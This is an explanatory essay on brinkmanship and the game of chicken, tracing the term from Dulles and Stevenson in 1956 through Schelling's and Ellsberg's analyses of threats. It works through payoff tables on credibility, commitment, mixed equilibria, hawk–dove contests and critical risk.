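# Brinkmanship, the game of chicken and threats that leave something to chance

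## The problem of incredible threats and the origins of brinkmanship in the 1950s

Brinkmanship means trying to win a dispute by deliberately raising the risk of disaster for both sides, so that the other side gives way first. The word dates from 1956, an American election year, when critics used it to disparage the nuclear diplomacy of President Dwight Eisenhower's administration. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling gave it a precise meaning in bargaining theory. People now use it for strikes, budget standoffs and trade disputes as well as nuclear crises.

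The puzzle behind brinkmanship is why anyone would believe a threat that would be ruinous to carry out. A threat is a warning that one party will harm another if the other does, or fails to do, some particular thing. Many threats are easy to believe. Schelling (1960) observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* that someone who threatens to fight if attacked is only announcing what they would want to do anyway. But carrying out a threat of nuclear war over a minor encroachment would ruin the threatener along with the target, and once the encroachment had happened, the threatener would have every reason to let it go.

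### Why a threat of mutual ruin is hard to believe

An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty precisely. A challenger is thinking of seizing a territory, and a defender has threatened all-out war if that happens. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, and the status quo has a payoff of 0.

| What happens | Challenger's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger holds back | 0 | 0 |
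| Challenger seizes the territory, defender accepts the loss | 1 | −1 |
| Challenger seizes the territory, defender goes to war | −100 | −100 |

Once the territory is gone, the defender accepts the loss, at −1, because war would bring −100. A challenger who can see this will seize the territory. The defender's threat of war is not credible, meaning that the challenger does not believe the defender would carry it out if defied. Bigger bombs do not solve this problem, because if the payoff from war is −1,000 for both sides instead of −100, the challenger has more to fear but the defender has even less reason to start it. Schelling compared such a threat to a long prison term for overtime parking: a threat is too large to deter only if its size makes people ignore it.

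Nash equilibrium, game theory's basic solution concept, does not rule out incredible threats. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. The example has two. In one, the challenger seizes the territory and the defender accepts. In the other, the defender plans to go to war, so the challenger holds back. The second qualifies because the defender never has to carry out the threat. Game theorists later added a stricter condition, subgame perfection, which only the first equilibrium meets. It requires every plan to remain the best choice even at points that the players never expect to reach.

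Real governments have private information about their own payoffs, which other governments can only estimate. The defender may care far more about honour, allies or revenge than outsiders suppose. If the challenger thinks there is a probability *p* that the defender would fight, then seizing the territory is worth (1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 100, which is negative when *p* exceeds 1/101, or just under 1%. So a threat of enormous harm can work even when the challenger thinks it will probably not be carried out, which is much of its appeal. But the threshold depends heavily on how much the challenger values the territory. If it values the territory at 50 instead of 1, the threat works only when *p* is above one third.

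Deterrence uses a threat to prevent an act that has not begun, while compellence uses one to force an act or to end something already under way. Schelling said the two differ in timing and in who has to move first. A driver who parks across the road can wait, leaving the other driver to decide whether to collide. Someone who wants the parked car to move has to act first, and often has to keep applying punishment until the other side complies.

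### Massive retaliation and its critics

An American threat made these questions urgent. On 12 January 1954 John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's Secretary of State, told the Council on Foreign Relations in New York that the United States would no longer try to match every Communist attack where it occurred. It would rely instead on "a great capacity to retaliate, instantly, by means and at places of our choosing". The policy soon became known as massive retaliation.

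Money was a large part of the case for massive retaliation. In *The Evolution of Foreign Policy*, Dulles (1954) put the cost of American security at over $50 billion a year, with projected deficits of $9 billion for 1953 and $11 billion for 1954. He argued that keeping an army ready to fight in both the Arctic and the tropics, with old weapons and new, would bankrupt the country. He compared deterrence to local policing, in which towns do not post an armed guard in every house because a community system for punishing burglars deters most of them. The comparison leaves out the risk that a country carrying out a nuclear threat could itself be destroyed, which a town does not face when its police arrest a burglar.

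Critics saw this within weeks. *Observations on Massive Retaliation* (1954), republished by Teaching American History, argued that atomic retaliation is a sure deterrent only for a country with a monopoly of the weapon or a vast lead in it, since otherwise the other side could retaliate in turn. An aggressor might also think a local aim was worth the risk of atomic war, as in the example above when the prize is large. The new policy also cut conventional forces, including three active Army divisions and 100,000 naval personnel. These cuts would make it harder to resist a local attack by local means, and so push Washington towards a choice between doing nothing and using atomic weapons.

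Henry Kissinger, then at Harvard, attacked the policy's vagueness, which its defenders said would keep an enemy cautious because it could not be sure of the American response. In a 1957 book that Jeffrey Kimball quotes in History News Network's *Did Thomas C. Schelling Invent the Madman Theory?*, Kissinger replied that vagueness might instead suggest that the United States did not mean to resist at all. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019) describes how strategists in the late 1950s came to see the policy as close to suicidal, since Moscow could reply, or soon would be able to, with thermonuclear missiles of its own. It was therefore doubtful that Washington would give up American cities because Soviet tanks had crossed the West German border.

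### Dulles, Stevenson and a new word

Dulles thought the record answered the critics. In an interview with James Shepley in the 16 January 1956 issue of *Life*, he described three occasions on which the administration had come close to war and, as he saw it, kept the peace by doing so. Time's *Foreign Relations* report of that month summarised them. In Korea in 1953, Dulles had warned China through the Indian prime minister that the United States would attack bases in Manchuria with atomic weapons unless the Communists signed a truce. In Indochina in 1954, his readiness to intervene had strengthened the British and French negotiating positions. In the Formosa Strait in 1954–55, American resolve had kept China from attacking islands held by the Chinese Nationalists.

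Dulles caused controversy by telling *Life* that it was "the necessary art" to "get to the verge without getting into the war", and that "if you are scared to go to the brink, you are lost". The magazine advertised the article on its cover with the words "How Dulles Gambled and Won". *Time* pointed out that his remarks were ambiguous, since he had first spoken of being brought to the verge of war, as if by others, and then of getting there as a skill. His critics focused on the second part. Adlai Stevenson, who was seeking the Democratic nomination for president, accused him of playing Russian roulette with the life of the nation. According to The Press' *"Brink of War" Article* (1956), Dulles conceded that the *Life* article was oversimplified but stood by the substance of his remarks.

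On 25 February 1956 Stevenson again attacked Dulles, this time for "boasting of his brinkmanship". Joshua Pollack, in Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017), traces the sentence to the next day's *New York Times*. In Pollack's version Dulles brings the country to the edge of "the nuclear abyss", whereas This Day in Quotes' *Origins of the terms "massive retaliation" and "brinkmanship"*, which places the speech in Hartford, Connecticut, has only "the abyss". According to the University of Richmond's *Word of the Week! Brinkmanship* (2025), the *Oxford English Dictionary* also traces the word to a 1956 *New York Times* story, while "on the brink of war" goes back to 1829. Stevenson added the ending, which echoed "gamesmanship", a word the humorist Stephen Potter had popularised for winning without quite cheating.

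Dulles admitted that nobody could prove mathematically that the threats had worked, but called it "a pretty fair inference". The evidence is weaker than he suggested. Stalin died in March 1953, a few months before the Korean truce, which gives a rival explanation for the Communists' change of course. The British Foreign Office also disputed Dulles's version of Indochina. Pollack adds that "deterrence" is a poor label for Korea and the Formosa Strait, where the fighting had already started and Washington wanted it to stop; the term for that is compellence. China had no nuclear weapons in any of the three cases. Its alliance with the Soviet Union made the danger to the United States real, but the threats were much less mutual than the ones that worried strategists a few years later.

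### Quemoy and Matsu

The decade's theories applied to two real crises in the Formosa Strait (now usually called the Taiwan Strait). After losing the Chinese civil war in 1949, Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists withdrew to Taiwan but kept Quemoy and Matsu, two groups of small islands just off the mainland coast. Communist artillery began shelling Quemoy in September 1954. Early in 1955 Congress passed the Formosa Resolution, which authorised the president to use American forces to defend Taiwan and related territories but did not name Quemoy or Matsu. According to Time's *John Foster Dulles*, an admiring account, Eisenhower then promised Chiang support on the islands in a private letter, and the Communists backed off.

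The resolution interested Schelling as an example of commitment, a step that removes or penalises one's own later option to back down. By staking national honour and prestige on the defence of Taiwan, the government had made abandoning the island more damaging to itself. In terms of the earlier example, yielding was now worse than −1 for the defender.

In August 1958 mainland China began a second, heavier bombardment of Quemoy. American warships escorted Nationalist supply ships towards the island, and in October Beijing reduced the shelling to alternate days. China did not capture Quemoy or Matsu in either crisis, which is consistent with successful deterrence but equally consistent with the Chinese government never having intended to invade.

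### Boston, RAND and the study of threats

The people who turned this diplomacy into theory moved between Harvard and the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that worked largely for the US Air Force. One was Daniel Ellsberg, a young economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers. In March 1959 he gave a series of public lectures in Boston, *The Art of Coercion*, including "Presidents as Perfect Detonators" and "The Political Uses of Madness". Harvard's student newspaper reported one of them as a comment on the Berlin crisis. Ellsberg objected in *To the Editors of the CRIMSON* that all six lectures were an abstract analysis of threats in bargaining.

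The lecture of 10 March, which RAND reprinted as Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), set out a game much like the one above. A victim can resist or comply, and a threatener can accept or punish. Since punishing is usually costly for the threatener too, every such threat has a built-in implausibility, and Ellsberg listed four ways to overcome it:

- The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, which deletes the option of accepting.
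- It can put up a forfeit that it loses if it fails to punish. With the numbers used earlier, the forfeit would have to cost the defender more than 99 before war became the better choice, so a little embarrassment would not do.
- It can leave the victim unsure what the rational course would be.
- It can appear irrational, or, as with Hitler, actually be so.

The last two change the victim's estimate of *p* but not the threatener's real incentives. Ellsberg was describing these methods, and Kimball found no sign that anyone in this circle recommended feigned madness as American policy in the late 1950s.

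Schelling came to the subject from economics. His articles on bargaining in 1956 and 1957 caught RAND's attention, and he spent the summer of 1957 there. He then turned to the danger of war by mistake, which was much in the news. As Wilson recounts, by October 1957 the US Strategic Air Command was keeping up to a third of its bombers on fifteen-minute alert, and a false alarm could send them towards Soviet territory. In April 1958 Dulles asked whether the Soviets might mistake such a flight for a real attack and fire first. That spring, in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) studied how each side's fear of the other's fear could push both towards a war that neither wanted.

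Nearly everyone who discussed accidental war wanted to make it less likely. Early in 1959, during a year at RAND, Schelling saw that the same danger could serve as a threat. A president might be unwilling to order a nuclear attack, but he could still take steps that made an unintended war more likely. In a letter to the strategist Bernard Brodie, Schelling wrote of threatening "to get ourselves and them somewhat dangerously involved", to a point where prudence on both sides might not save them.

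Many accounts trace this idea to game theory, and in particular to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other, each waiting for the other to swerve. Wilson doubts this because Schelling did not work with a formal version of chicken, and the payoff table for the game dates from the mid-1960s. Wilson points instead to the models of a self-correcting national economy on which Schelling had trained in the 1940s. Wilson's evidence is that the mathematics is closely similar, though Schelling never recognised the connection.

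### Two different brinks

Dulles and Schelling both wrote about going to the brink, but they meant different things by it. Dulles meant showing a willingness to fight. In a speech in San Francisco that Time excerpted, he said that deterrence needed both retaliatory power and the will to use it, and that the will had to be plain to the enemy. The decision for war would stay with the president throughout. The cartoonist Herblock caught this in a drawing of Dulles pushing Uncle Sam towards a cliff and assuring him, "I can always pull you back."

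Schelling defined brinkmanship as "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war", and held that the person creating the risk must not fully control it. In his view, someone who can always pull back is not yet at the brink. Dulles had pictured the brink as an edge from which a steady leader can look down, whereas Schelling pictured a slope on which both sides may slip. Stevenson's jibe about Russian roulette misrepresented what Dulles thought he was doing, but it comes rather close to Schelling's idea.

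The two accounts differ in what the other side has to believe. On Dulles's account, China held back from Quemoy because it thought Eisenhower would choose to fight. Schelling suggested that the Chinese or the Russians may have been sure the Americans would do everything they could to keep a war small, and meant to be just as careful themselves, but were still afraid because nobody fully understood how small wars grow into large ones. He offered this as an argument one could make and cited no Chinese or Soviet evidence for it.

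## The game of chicken: who yields, and why commitment helps

Chicken is a two-player game in which each player wants the other to yield, and disaster follows if neither does. Both choose at the same moment, so neither can wait to see what the other has done. In the territory example above, by contrast, the challenger moved first and the defender then decided how to respond.

In this game, W is the gain from prevailing, L is the loss from yielding to someone who stands firm, and C is the loss from disaster. All three are measured relative to a draw, in which both sides yield and each gets 0. Each cell of the table gives the first driver's payoff, then the second driver's.

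| | Second driver yields | Second driver defies |
|---|---|---|
| First driver yields | 0, 0 | −L, W |
| First driver defies | W, −L | −C, −C |

The game is chicken because C is larger than L. Each driver does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. A driver who expects the other to swerve should keep going, since W is better than 0. A driver who expects the other to keep going should swerve, since losing L is better than losing C.

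If L is larger than C, the same table describes the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual story, each of two suspects does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both kept quiet. In the table, defying is likewise the better choice against either move, so both players defy and both lose C. Because that is the only predictable outcome, a promise to defy changes nothing, whereas in chicken it can decide the result if the other player believes it.

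Chicken has two Nash equilibria in pure strategies, meaning strategies without randomization. In one, the first driver defies and the second yields, and in the other the roles are reversed. Neither driver can gain by changing strategy alone, because the one who yields would lose C instead of L and the one who defies would get 0 instead of W. Subgame perfection, which ruled out the empty threat in the territory example, does not help to choose between the equilibria, because the drivers move simultaneously and there is no later move at which to test a plan. The theory predicts that one driver will yield but not which one, and the drivers disagree only about who it should be.

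### Choosing at random

There is also a third equilibrium, in which both drivers use mixed strategies. A mixed strategy, as Aumann (1974) explained in *Subjectivity and Correlation in Randomized Strategies*, selects a pure strategy by means of a random device such as a coin or a roulette wheel. A driver will leave the choice to chance only if defying and yielding are worth the same on average. Suppose the other driver defies with probability *q*. Then:

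- Defying is worth (1 − *q*)W − *q*C.
- Yielding is worth −*q*L.

Setting the two equal gives W = *q*(W + C − L), so *q* = W/(W + C − L). If both drivers defy with this probability, neither can do better by changing strategy. When W and L are both 1, the results are as follows.

| | C = 10 | C = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each driver defies | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of a crash | 1% | 0.01% |
| Chance that exactly one driver prevails | 18% | 1.98% |
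| Chance that both yield | 81% | 98.01% |
| Average payoff to each driver | −0.1 | −0.01 |

Making the crash ten times worse makes it a hundred times less likely, so the drivers do better on average. This is a small version of a familiar argument for nuclear deterrence, that the weapons keep the peace because they are so terrible.

The argument is weaker than it appears from the table. In this equilibrium each driver defies just often enough to leave the other indifferent, so a driver's own payoffs have no effect on how often that driver defies. Suppose the second driver comes to value winning at 5 instead of 1, with C still at 10. The second driver still defies 10% of the time, but the first now has to defy with probability 5/14, or about 36%. The second driver prevails in about 6% of games and the first in about 32%, so the one who wants the prize more is much less likely to get it, which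 is a strange prediction for a real dispute. The calculation also assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs exactly, and governments don't have that knowledge.

### Hawks, doves and owners

Animals can play a version of the game without calculating anything. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why animals of the same species seldom fight to the death, even though the winner gains mates or territory. Male snakes of many species, for example, wrestle without using their fangs. This restraint was usually explained as good for the species, but Maynard Smith and Price showed that it can also benefit the individual. They looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy, which is roughly one that no rare mutant can beat once most of the population has adopted it.

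One simulation ran 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies, with 60 points for winning and −100 for a serious injury. "Hawk" always attacked dangerously, and "Mouse" fled as soon as its opponent did so. Hawks averaged −19.5 against other Hawks, while Mice averaged 19.5 against Hawks, so Mice could invade a population of Hawks. A strategy of fighting harmlessly but hitting back when attacked dangerously was stable. Hawk could become stable if the chance of serious injury from a single attack rose from 10% to 90%, which rewarded striking first. It could also become stable if retreat carried the same penalty as serious injury. In the terms used for chicken, that makes L equal to C, so there is no reason to yield.

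The textbook version has only two strategies. A hawk fights until one side is hurt or retreats, while a dove threatens but never fights. Let V be the value of the resource and K the loss from an injury. Two hawks average (V − K)/2 each, two doves average V/2 each, and when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets V and the dove gets 0. If K is larger than V, this is chicken. Relative to the doves' V/2, W and L are both V/2 and C is K/2, so the formula for *q* gives V/K. *Evolutionary Game Theory* (Carr, 2025) gives the same fraction as the stable share of hawks. Hawks do better than doves when they are rarer than that and worse when they are more common, so the population drifts back towards the stable share.

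With V at 60 and K at 100, 60% of the animals are hawks and 36% of meetings turn into fights. The average payoff is 12, compared with 30 if every animal were a dove. Natural selection has time to correct the mixture because the animals play this game over and over, but two governments in a nuclear crisis have no such process to rely on.

Real animals often avoid a fight by following a simpler rule, in which the owner of a territory is prepared to fight and the intruder retreats. Biologists call this strategy Bourgeois, and it is stable when K exceeds V. An owner who expects the intruder to retreat should act as a hawk, and an intruder who expects the owner to fight should leave. The owner need not be stronger or value the territory more. In *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, Maynard Smith (1989) looked back on his work with Geoff Parker and wrote that it was almost as if animals could toss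 a coin to decide the winner. Other researchers had tried hard to show that owners valued the resource more. Maynard Smith replied that this was sometimes true but usually irrelevant.

The opposite rule, in which the owner leaves and the intruder takes over, is equally stable in the model. The lecture notes *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011) call it the Paradoxical strategy and give the example of a social spider that moves out of its web when an intruder arrives. The model therefore shows that a convention can settle the contest, but not why the convention usually favours the owner.

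Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, found a more serious difficulty. Suppose an animal can breed only on a territory, territories last a long time and vacant ones are rare. If everyone respects ownership, an animal without a territory will probably never breed, so it loses almost nothing by risking death in a fight. Grafen called this the desperado effect. It raises L close to C, and the convention then breaks down. Respect for ownership can therefore settle only contests that do not matter much to the animals. A sunny patch on a woodland floor, which speckled wood butterflies occupy for a short time, may qualify because another patch will soon appear. This implies that in human disputes, a convention favouring whoever already holds the territory will be weakest where the other side has least to lose.

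### Traffic lights

A rule that older animals always win avoids the desperado effect. A young animal still has reason to retreat, because it will win when it is older. Traffic lights work in a similar way, since a driver who gets a red light today is as likely to get green as red tomorrow.

Aumann's correlated equilibrium covers both cases. An outside signal recommends a move to each player, and each does best by following it as long as the other does. A driver facing a red light knows that the other driver has a green one and will go, so stopping is the better choice even without police. With W = L = 1 and C = 10, a light that gives each driver green half the time yields an average payoff of 0 for each and no crashes, compared with −0.1 and an average of one crash per hundred games in the mixed equilibrium.

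Drivers sometimes do better when each sees only part of the signal. Take W = 1, L = 4 and C = 6, so yielding is painful. A mediator draws one of three equally likely cards, labelled "both yield", "only the first yields" and "only the second yields", and tells each driver only their own instruction. A driver told to defy can do so safely, because the other must have been told to yield. A driver told to yield knows only that the other is equally likely to yield or defy. Yielding is then worth −2 on average and defying −2.5, so the driver yields. The average payoff over all three cards is −1, compared with −1.5 for an ordinary traffic light and about −1.33 for independent randomising. The mediator does better because both drivers sometimes yield at once, which they would not do if they could see the whole card.

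Governments in a crisis have no mediator to draw a card and signal who should yield. They would have to agree on the signal in advance, and a government that expects to win without one has little reason to agree. The nearest substitutes are conventions that both sides already recognise, such as a border or a ceasefire line, and these tend to favour the same side each time.

### Throwing away the steering wheel

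A player can also try to choose the equilibrium alone by making a commitment. In the New Statesman's account of chicken, the logic of the game tempts drivers to feign drunkenness or even throw the steering wheel out of the window. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND and later at the Hudson Institute, called such tactics the "rationality of irrationality". In a passage that the Hudson Institute has reprinted, he defined them as drawing a rational advantage from irrational conduct or the expectation of it.

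Throwing away the steering wheel works even if the driver is not mad. As long as the first driver can steer, a threat to keep going is doubtful for the same reason as Dulles's threat of massive retaliation. Once the wheel is gone, the first driver can no longer swerve, so the second driver has no reason to doubt the threat. With W = L = 1 and C = 10 again, the second driver would lose 1 by swerving or 10 by crashing, and so swerves. The first driver gets 1, instead of an average of −0.1 in the mixed equilibrium.

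Losing the ability to swerve helps a driver in chicken because the other driver can no longer count on him to do it. This differs from a decision made alone, where an unwanted option does no harm because it can be ignored. A forfeit of the kind Ellsberg described would also work if it reduced the driver's payoff from swerving by more than 9. Governments usually have to rely on forfeits, which leave them able to back down, as Eisenhower still could after the Formosa Resolution.

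As with the threat of war over the territory, the second driver does not have to be certain that the wheel is gone to have reason to yield. If the first driver would definitely swerve when still able to steer, the second does better to yield once the chance that the wheel is really gone is above 10%, or above 1% if C is 100. The first driver therefore has a strong incentive to bluff by throwing out a spare wheel and keeping the real one.

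Maynard Smith and Price saw the same problem among animals. If some individuals fight recklessly and others have learned to avoid them, an animal can gain by faking uncontrollable rage. But once most of the rage is fake, others gain by challenging animals that display it. They suggested that an animal might therefore benefit from a madness that others could recognise and that it could not fake. They gave a possible example in musth, a periodic state in male elephants in which a dark fluid runs down the face and other elephants keep away.

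**A commitment cannot influence a driver who does not see it.** In the mixed equilibrium, each driver defies 10% of the time, so the chance of a crash is 1%. If the first driver commits to defying and the second does not notice, the chance rises to 10%. The first driver gains nothing on average, because defying and yielding already had the same expected payoff. The Soviet Union makes this mistake in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*. It builds a machine that will destroy the world automatically after a nuclear attack, but puts off announcing it for a few days, and the attack comes first.

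If both drivers throw out their steering wheels at once, a crash is certain, although either driver's move would have won against an opponent who could still steer. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay about artificial superintelligence, describes the same problem for two parties who bind themselves to severe threats before looking at what the other has done. Neither can back down, so both carry out their threats.

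Deciding whether to throw out the wheel is itself a game of chicken, played one step earlier. Suppose each driver decides secretly, both then see the result, and if both wheels are still in place they play the mixed equilibrium as before. Working backwards, we find that each driver throws out the wheel with a probability of about 11%. The total chance of a crash is then about 2%, compared with 1% when the wheels could not be removed, and the average payoff falls from −0.1 to about −0.2. So commitment helps a driver when only that driver can commit, but in this example it leaves both worse off when both can.

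**Each driver has a reason to commit before the other.** A driver who sees that the other has already thrown out the steering wheel has to swerve. But the earlier one side commits, the less it knows about what the dispute is worth or whether the other side has already committed. The essay on superintelligence disputes the idea that time pressure must force agents to commit so fast. Human drivers have at least a crude defence, which is not to look. A discarded wheel has no effect on a blindfolded driver, so an opponent who knows about the blindfold has much less reason to discard the wheel. But a blindfolded driver may also hit a car that could not have swerved.

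### Russell's analogy and its limits

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, in *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959), used chicken to attack the nuclear policies of both East and West. Russell wrote that Dulles's brinkmanship was adapted from a sport of "youthful degenerates", who drove fast cars at each other along a white line until one driver swerved and became an object of contempt. The boys risked only their own lives, but statesmen playing the same game also risked the lives of hundreds of millions of other people. Each side admired its own statesmen for their courage and condemned the other side's, but Russell thought both sides were to blame.

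Russell expected the game to end badly if it went on. Part of the danger is that small risks accumulate. If each game carries an independent 1% chance of a crash, the chance of at least one crash in 100 games is about 63%. With the 0.01% risk from the C = 100 example, it is only about 1%, so the danger depends heavily on the risk per game, which nobody knows. But Russell himself argued that after enough rounds the players would come to see loss of face as worse than nuclear annihilation, and then neither side would swerve. In the payoff table, L would rise above C in the players' minds, and chicken would become a prisoner's dilemma in which both defy.

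Kahn shared some of this fear. A 1965 review in The New York Review of Books quotes his warning that war might well result from chicken being "played once too often", as the danger came to look less real than the prestige at stake. But Kahn also explained that a government might play anyway because a side desperate to settle without any risk of harm is likely to get a very bad bargain. If one side always yields, the other collects W every time. Russell was right that both sides share the blame for such a game, but neither side can decide from that what to do when the other refuses to swerve.

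Another objection is that a crisis unfolds over time, while the payoff table treats it as a single simultaneous choice. Drivers can watch each other as they approach, and each can wait a little longer and still swerve, although the danger grows. Governments have days or weeks in which to make partial concessions or talk in private. The table is still useful for showing why each side wants to look immovable, but showing how long they will hold out requires a model of chicken over time.

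The table also leaves out accidents. In the 1955 film *Rebel Without a Cause*, two teenagers race stolen cars towards a cliff, and the first to jump out is the chicken. One of them tries to jump, but his sleeve catches in the car door and he goes over the edge. In the payoff table, a player who decides to yield is always safe, whereas Schelling's kind of brinkmanship depends on the possibility of yielding too late.

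## The threat that leaves something to chance

A president who threatens nuclear war can still back down by not giving the order, unlike a driver who has thrown out the steering wheel. In the eighth chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling proposed another way to make a ruinous threat believable, by leaving part of the outcome to chance. The threatener then tells the other side, "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure".

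### The argument and its premises

Schelling did not set the chapter out as a proof, but his argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. No government can credibly threaten to choose certain mutual destruction, as the territory example showed.
2. Some actions short of all-out war make all-out war more likely, even if neither government ever chooses it.
3. A government may rationally take such an action if the stakes are high enough and the risk is low enough.
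4. The other government can end the risk, or at least reduce it, by yielding.
5. So a government can use such an action, or the prospect of one, to make the other side yield.

The whole argument depends on the empirical claim that war can come without anyone choosing it. If leaders had complete control, they could refuse to take any step towards war, and the threat would be as hard to believe as before. Whether yielding ends the danger is also an empirical question, since a false alarm could still start a war the day after a concession, while both sides' forces were on alert. The claim about certain destruction rests on an assumption about what leaders value, which few people would dispute when the prize is a small territory. The claim about rational risk-taking is mostly arithmetic. The argument also requires the other side to notice the danger, which is why Schelling's definition of brinkmanship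 includes a "recognizable" risk.

Schelling argued that war could start unintentionally because of the way governments make decisions. They act on incomplete evidence, and each side can misjudge how firmly the other is committed. Even when leaders are calm, a decision may depend on who is in the room, which studies are ready and what a subordinate does with delegated authority. Secrecy also limits how far a government can prepare. He concluded that no government has a firm plan for every important contingency, so none can fully predict its own behaviour.

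These observations are reasonable, but they don't show how large the danger is. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, noted that Schelling gave no systematic evidence that events could get out of control in this way. Later research on accidents and the command of nuclear forces supplied much of that evidence, but researchers still disagree about whether leaders can deliberately use the danger.

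A government can also pose this kind of threat without meaning to. Suppose American forces go on alert whenever the Soviet Union puts pressure on a neighbour, and a false alarm is more likely to start a war when forces are on alert. The risk of war then rises and falls with Soviet behaviour, even if Washington ordered the alert only as a precaution.

### Bluffs, certain threats and guesswork

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling pictured two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff, one of whom wants to frighten the other. If the ground is firm and neither climber gets dizzy, walking closer to the edge achieves nothing. The climber could threaten to jump, but nobody would believe it. Loose stones and gusts of wind make the threat work, because a climber near the edge may then fall by accident and pull the other down.

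A climber on firm ground who pretends to be about to jump is bluffing. If the other climber ignores the threat, nothing happens and both learn it was empty. On loose stones, ignoring the threat leaves both climbers in danger as long as one of them stays near the edge.

A threat that is certain to be carried out, like throwing away the steering wheel in chicken, works well against an opponent who understands it and is able to stop. But the opponent may be irrational, or may be acting through allies it cannot control. If a threat of certain war fails for such a reason, the threatener must either fight the war or lose all credibility. Schelling compared this with threatening a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war, which would give a threatener who had misjudged the opponent odds of nineteen to one of escaping. A smaller risk is also less frightening, however, and choosing the best odds is a separate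 problem.

This kind of chance differs from ordinary uncertainty about an opponent's intentions. In the territory example, the challenger put a probability *p* on the defender choosing to fight, but the defender could know what it would do. Schelling had this difference in mind when he criticised the popular advice to "keep the enemy guessing". A government that says it *may* retaliate admits that it has kept the choice for itself, and the enemy can guess that it would rather not. If it then lets a challenge pass, it confirms the guess. A government no longer fully controls the choice if it has put its troops so close to the likely fighting that it is unsure whether it could keep them out. Spies who could expose an empty threat still could not tell Moscow how an accident would turn out.

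### Why a small war threatens a large one

During the 1950s, American troops in Europe served as a "trip wire", meant to convince Moscow that an attack there would automatically bring the United States into the war. Such a wire is usually thought either to set off all-out war or to fail. Schelling suggested imagining a series of wires instead, each attached to a chance mechanism, so that the daily probability of an explosion rises as the attacker crosses more of them.

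He made the same point about limited war in general. Fighting a limited war brings direct losses, such as casualties and territory, and raises the risk of general war for both sides. The extra risk may deter an attacker even if the defender has little hope of winning the local fight. A new weapon or a wider area of operations should be judged by this risk too, because making the war harder to control may frighten the other side more than any result on the battlefield.

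Schelling therefore argued that a side in danger of losing a limited war might do better to keep the risk of all-out war "within moderate limits above zero" than to focus on keeping the war limited. To do this, it would have to take a step that left everyone less sure of keeping the war under control, such as sending more troops or taking on a headstrong ally, because simply announcing that its readiness for all-out war had risen from 2% to 7% overnight would not work. Ideally the step would be irreversible, so that only the enemy's withdrawal could reduce the danger.

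Schelling's real-world example was the landing of American troops in Lebanon in 1958. He thought it had succeeded because it was risky, but he gave no evidence of what Soviet leaders had feared.

### Rocking the boat

In compellence, the threatener has to move first, so it usually has to start the risk before the other side responds. An army that wants to deter an advance can burn the bridges behind it and wait. To force the enemy to retreat, in Schelling's image, it has to set fire to the grass behind it when the wind is blowing towards the enemy. It might make sense to start a moderate risk of disaster, though not a certain disaster, if the other side can comply before the risk grows too large.

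Two people in a rowing boat show the difference between threatening a disaster and creating a risk of one. If one says "row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other has no reason to believe it. If the first starts rocking the boat so that it may tip, the threat is much more impressive, because both are now in danger and rowing would end it. This works only if the rocking is really dangerous.

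Schelling's purest example of such a threat is a little black box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day, and with a probability known to both sides, the box sets off total war. The owner shows the Russians that the box will keep running until they meet the owner's demands and that the owner cannot switch it off. The Russians therefore do not have to believe that the owner would ever choose war, and they have little reason to wait for the owner to lose nerve. But they need time to comply, and if the daily chance were one in two, the box would probably destroy both sides before the Russians had organised a withdrawal.

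No government has such a box, so Schelling imagined a cruder substitute. A European country with a modest nuclear force wants Soviet troops out of Hungary. Moscow ignores its threat of outright attack, because carrying it out would be suicidal. The country then sends one missile a day over the Soviet Union, each carrying a nuclear weapon and a device that may detonate it at random. The explosions would do damage, but the main pressure would come from the danger that one of the daily incidents would lead to a general war neither government wanted.

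Unlike the owner of the box, this country could stop at any time. Moscow might therefore hold out, hoping the missiles would stop before it had to give in, and the dispute would become a war of nerves. That would still be better for the country making the demand, since Moscow would have kept Hungary if neither side had acted.

### What surviving a crisis proves

Suppose Soviet leaders estimate that a crisis will raise the risk of war that month from very small to not so small. They go ahead, and no war follows. Schelling thought they would have little reason to change their estimate, just as someone who survives one round of Russian roulette should not conclude that the game is safe.

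The comparison with Russian roulette slightly overstates the point. A player knows the odds and learns nothing about them by surviving, whereas a government is unsure of the odds and can learn a little. Suppose a government initially thinks a crisis is equally likely to carry a 1% or a 20% risk of war. One peaceful ending lowers the probability of the 20% figure from 50% to about 45%, and ten similar crises that end peacefully lower it to about 11%. If the two possibilities were 0.1% and 1%, one peaceful ending would lower the probability of the higher figure only to 49.8%.

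A threat that leaves something to chance can fail to move the opponent, do no harm and still be believable the next time, which is rarely true of a bluff. Surviving one crisis also gives leaders little reason to conclude that they had it under control.

### Critical risk

How much danger should a government accept before it gives way? Suppose it can either yield now, losing L, or stand firm and run a probability *r* of disaster. Assume that the other side is certain to yield if disaster does not come. Then:

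- Yielding is worth −L.
- Standing firm is worth (1 − *r*)W − *r*C.

Standing firm is better when (1 − *r*)W − *r*C is greater than −L, which rearranges to *r*(W + C) < W + L. The highest risk worth accepting, known as the critical risk, is therefore (W + L)/(W + C). If W and L are both 1 and C is 10, the critical risk is 2/11, or about 18%. Powell derives the same formula in different notation and uses it to define a state's resolve. Resolve in this sense depends on what is at stake and need not reflect a leader's courage.

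| Gain from prevailing (W) | Loss from yielding (L) | Loss from disaster (C) | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 18% |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 2% |
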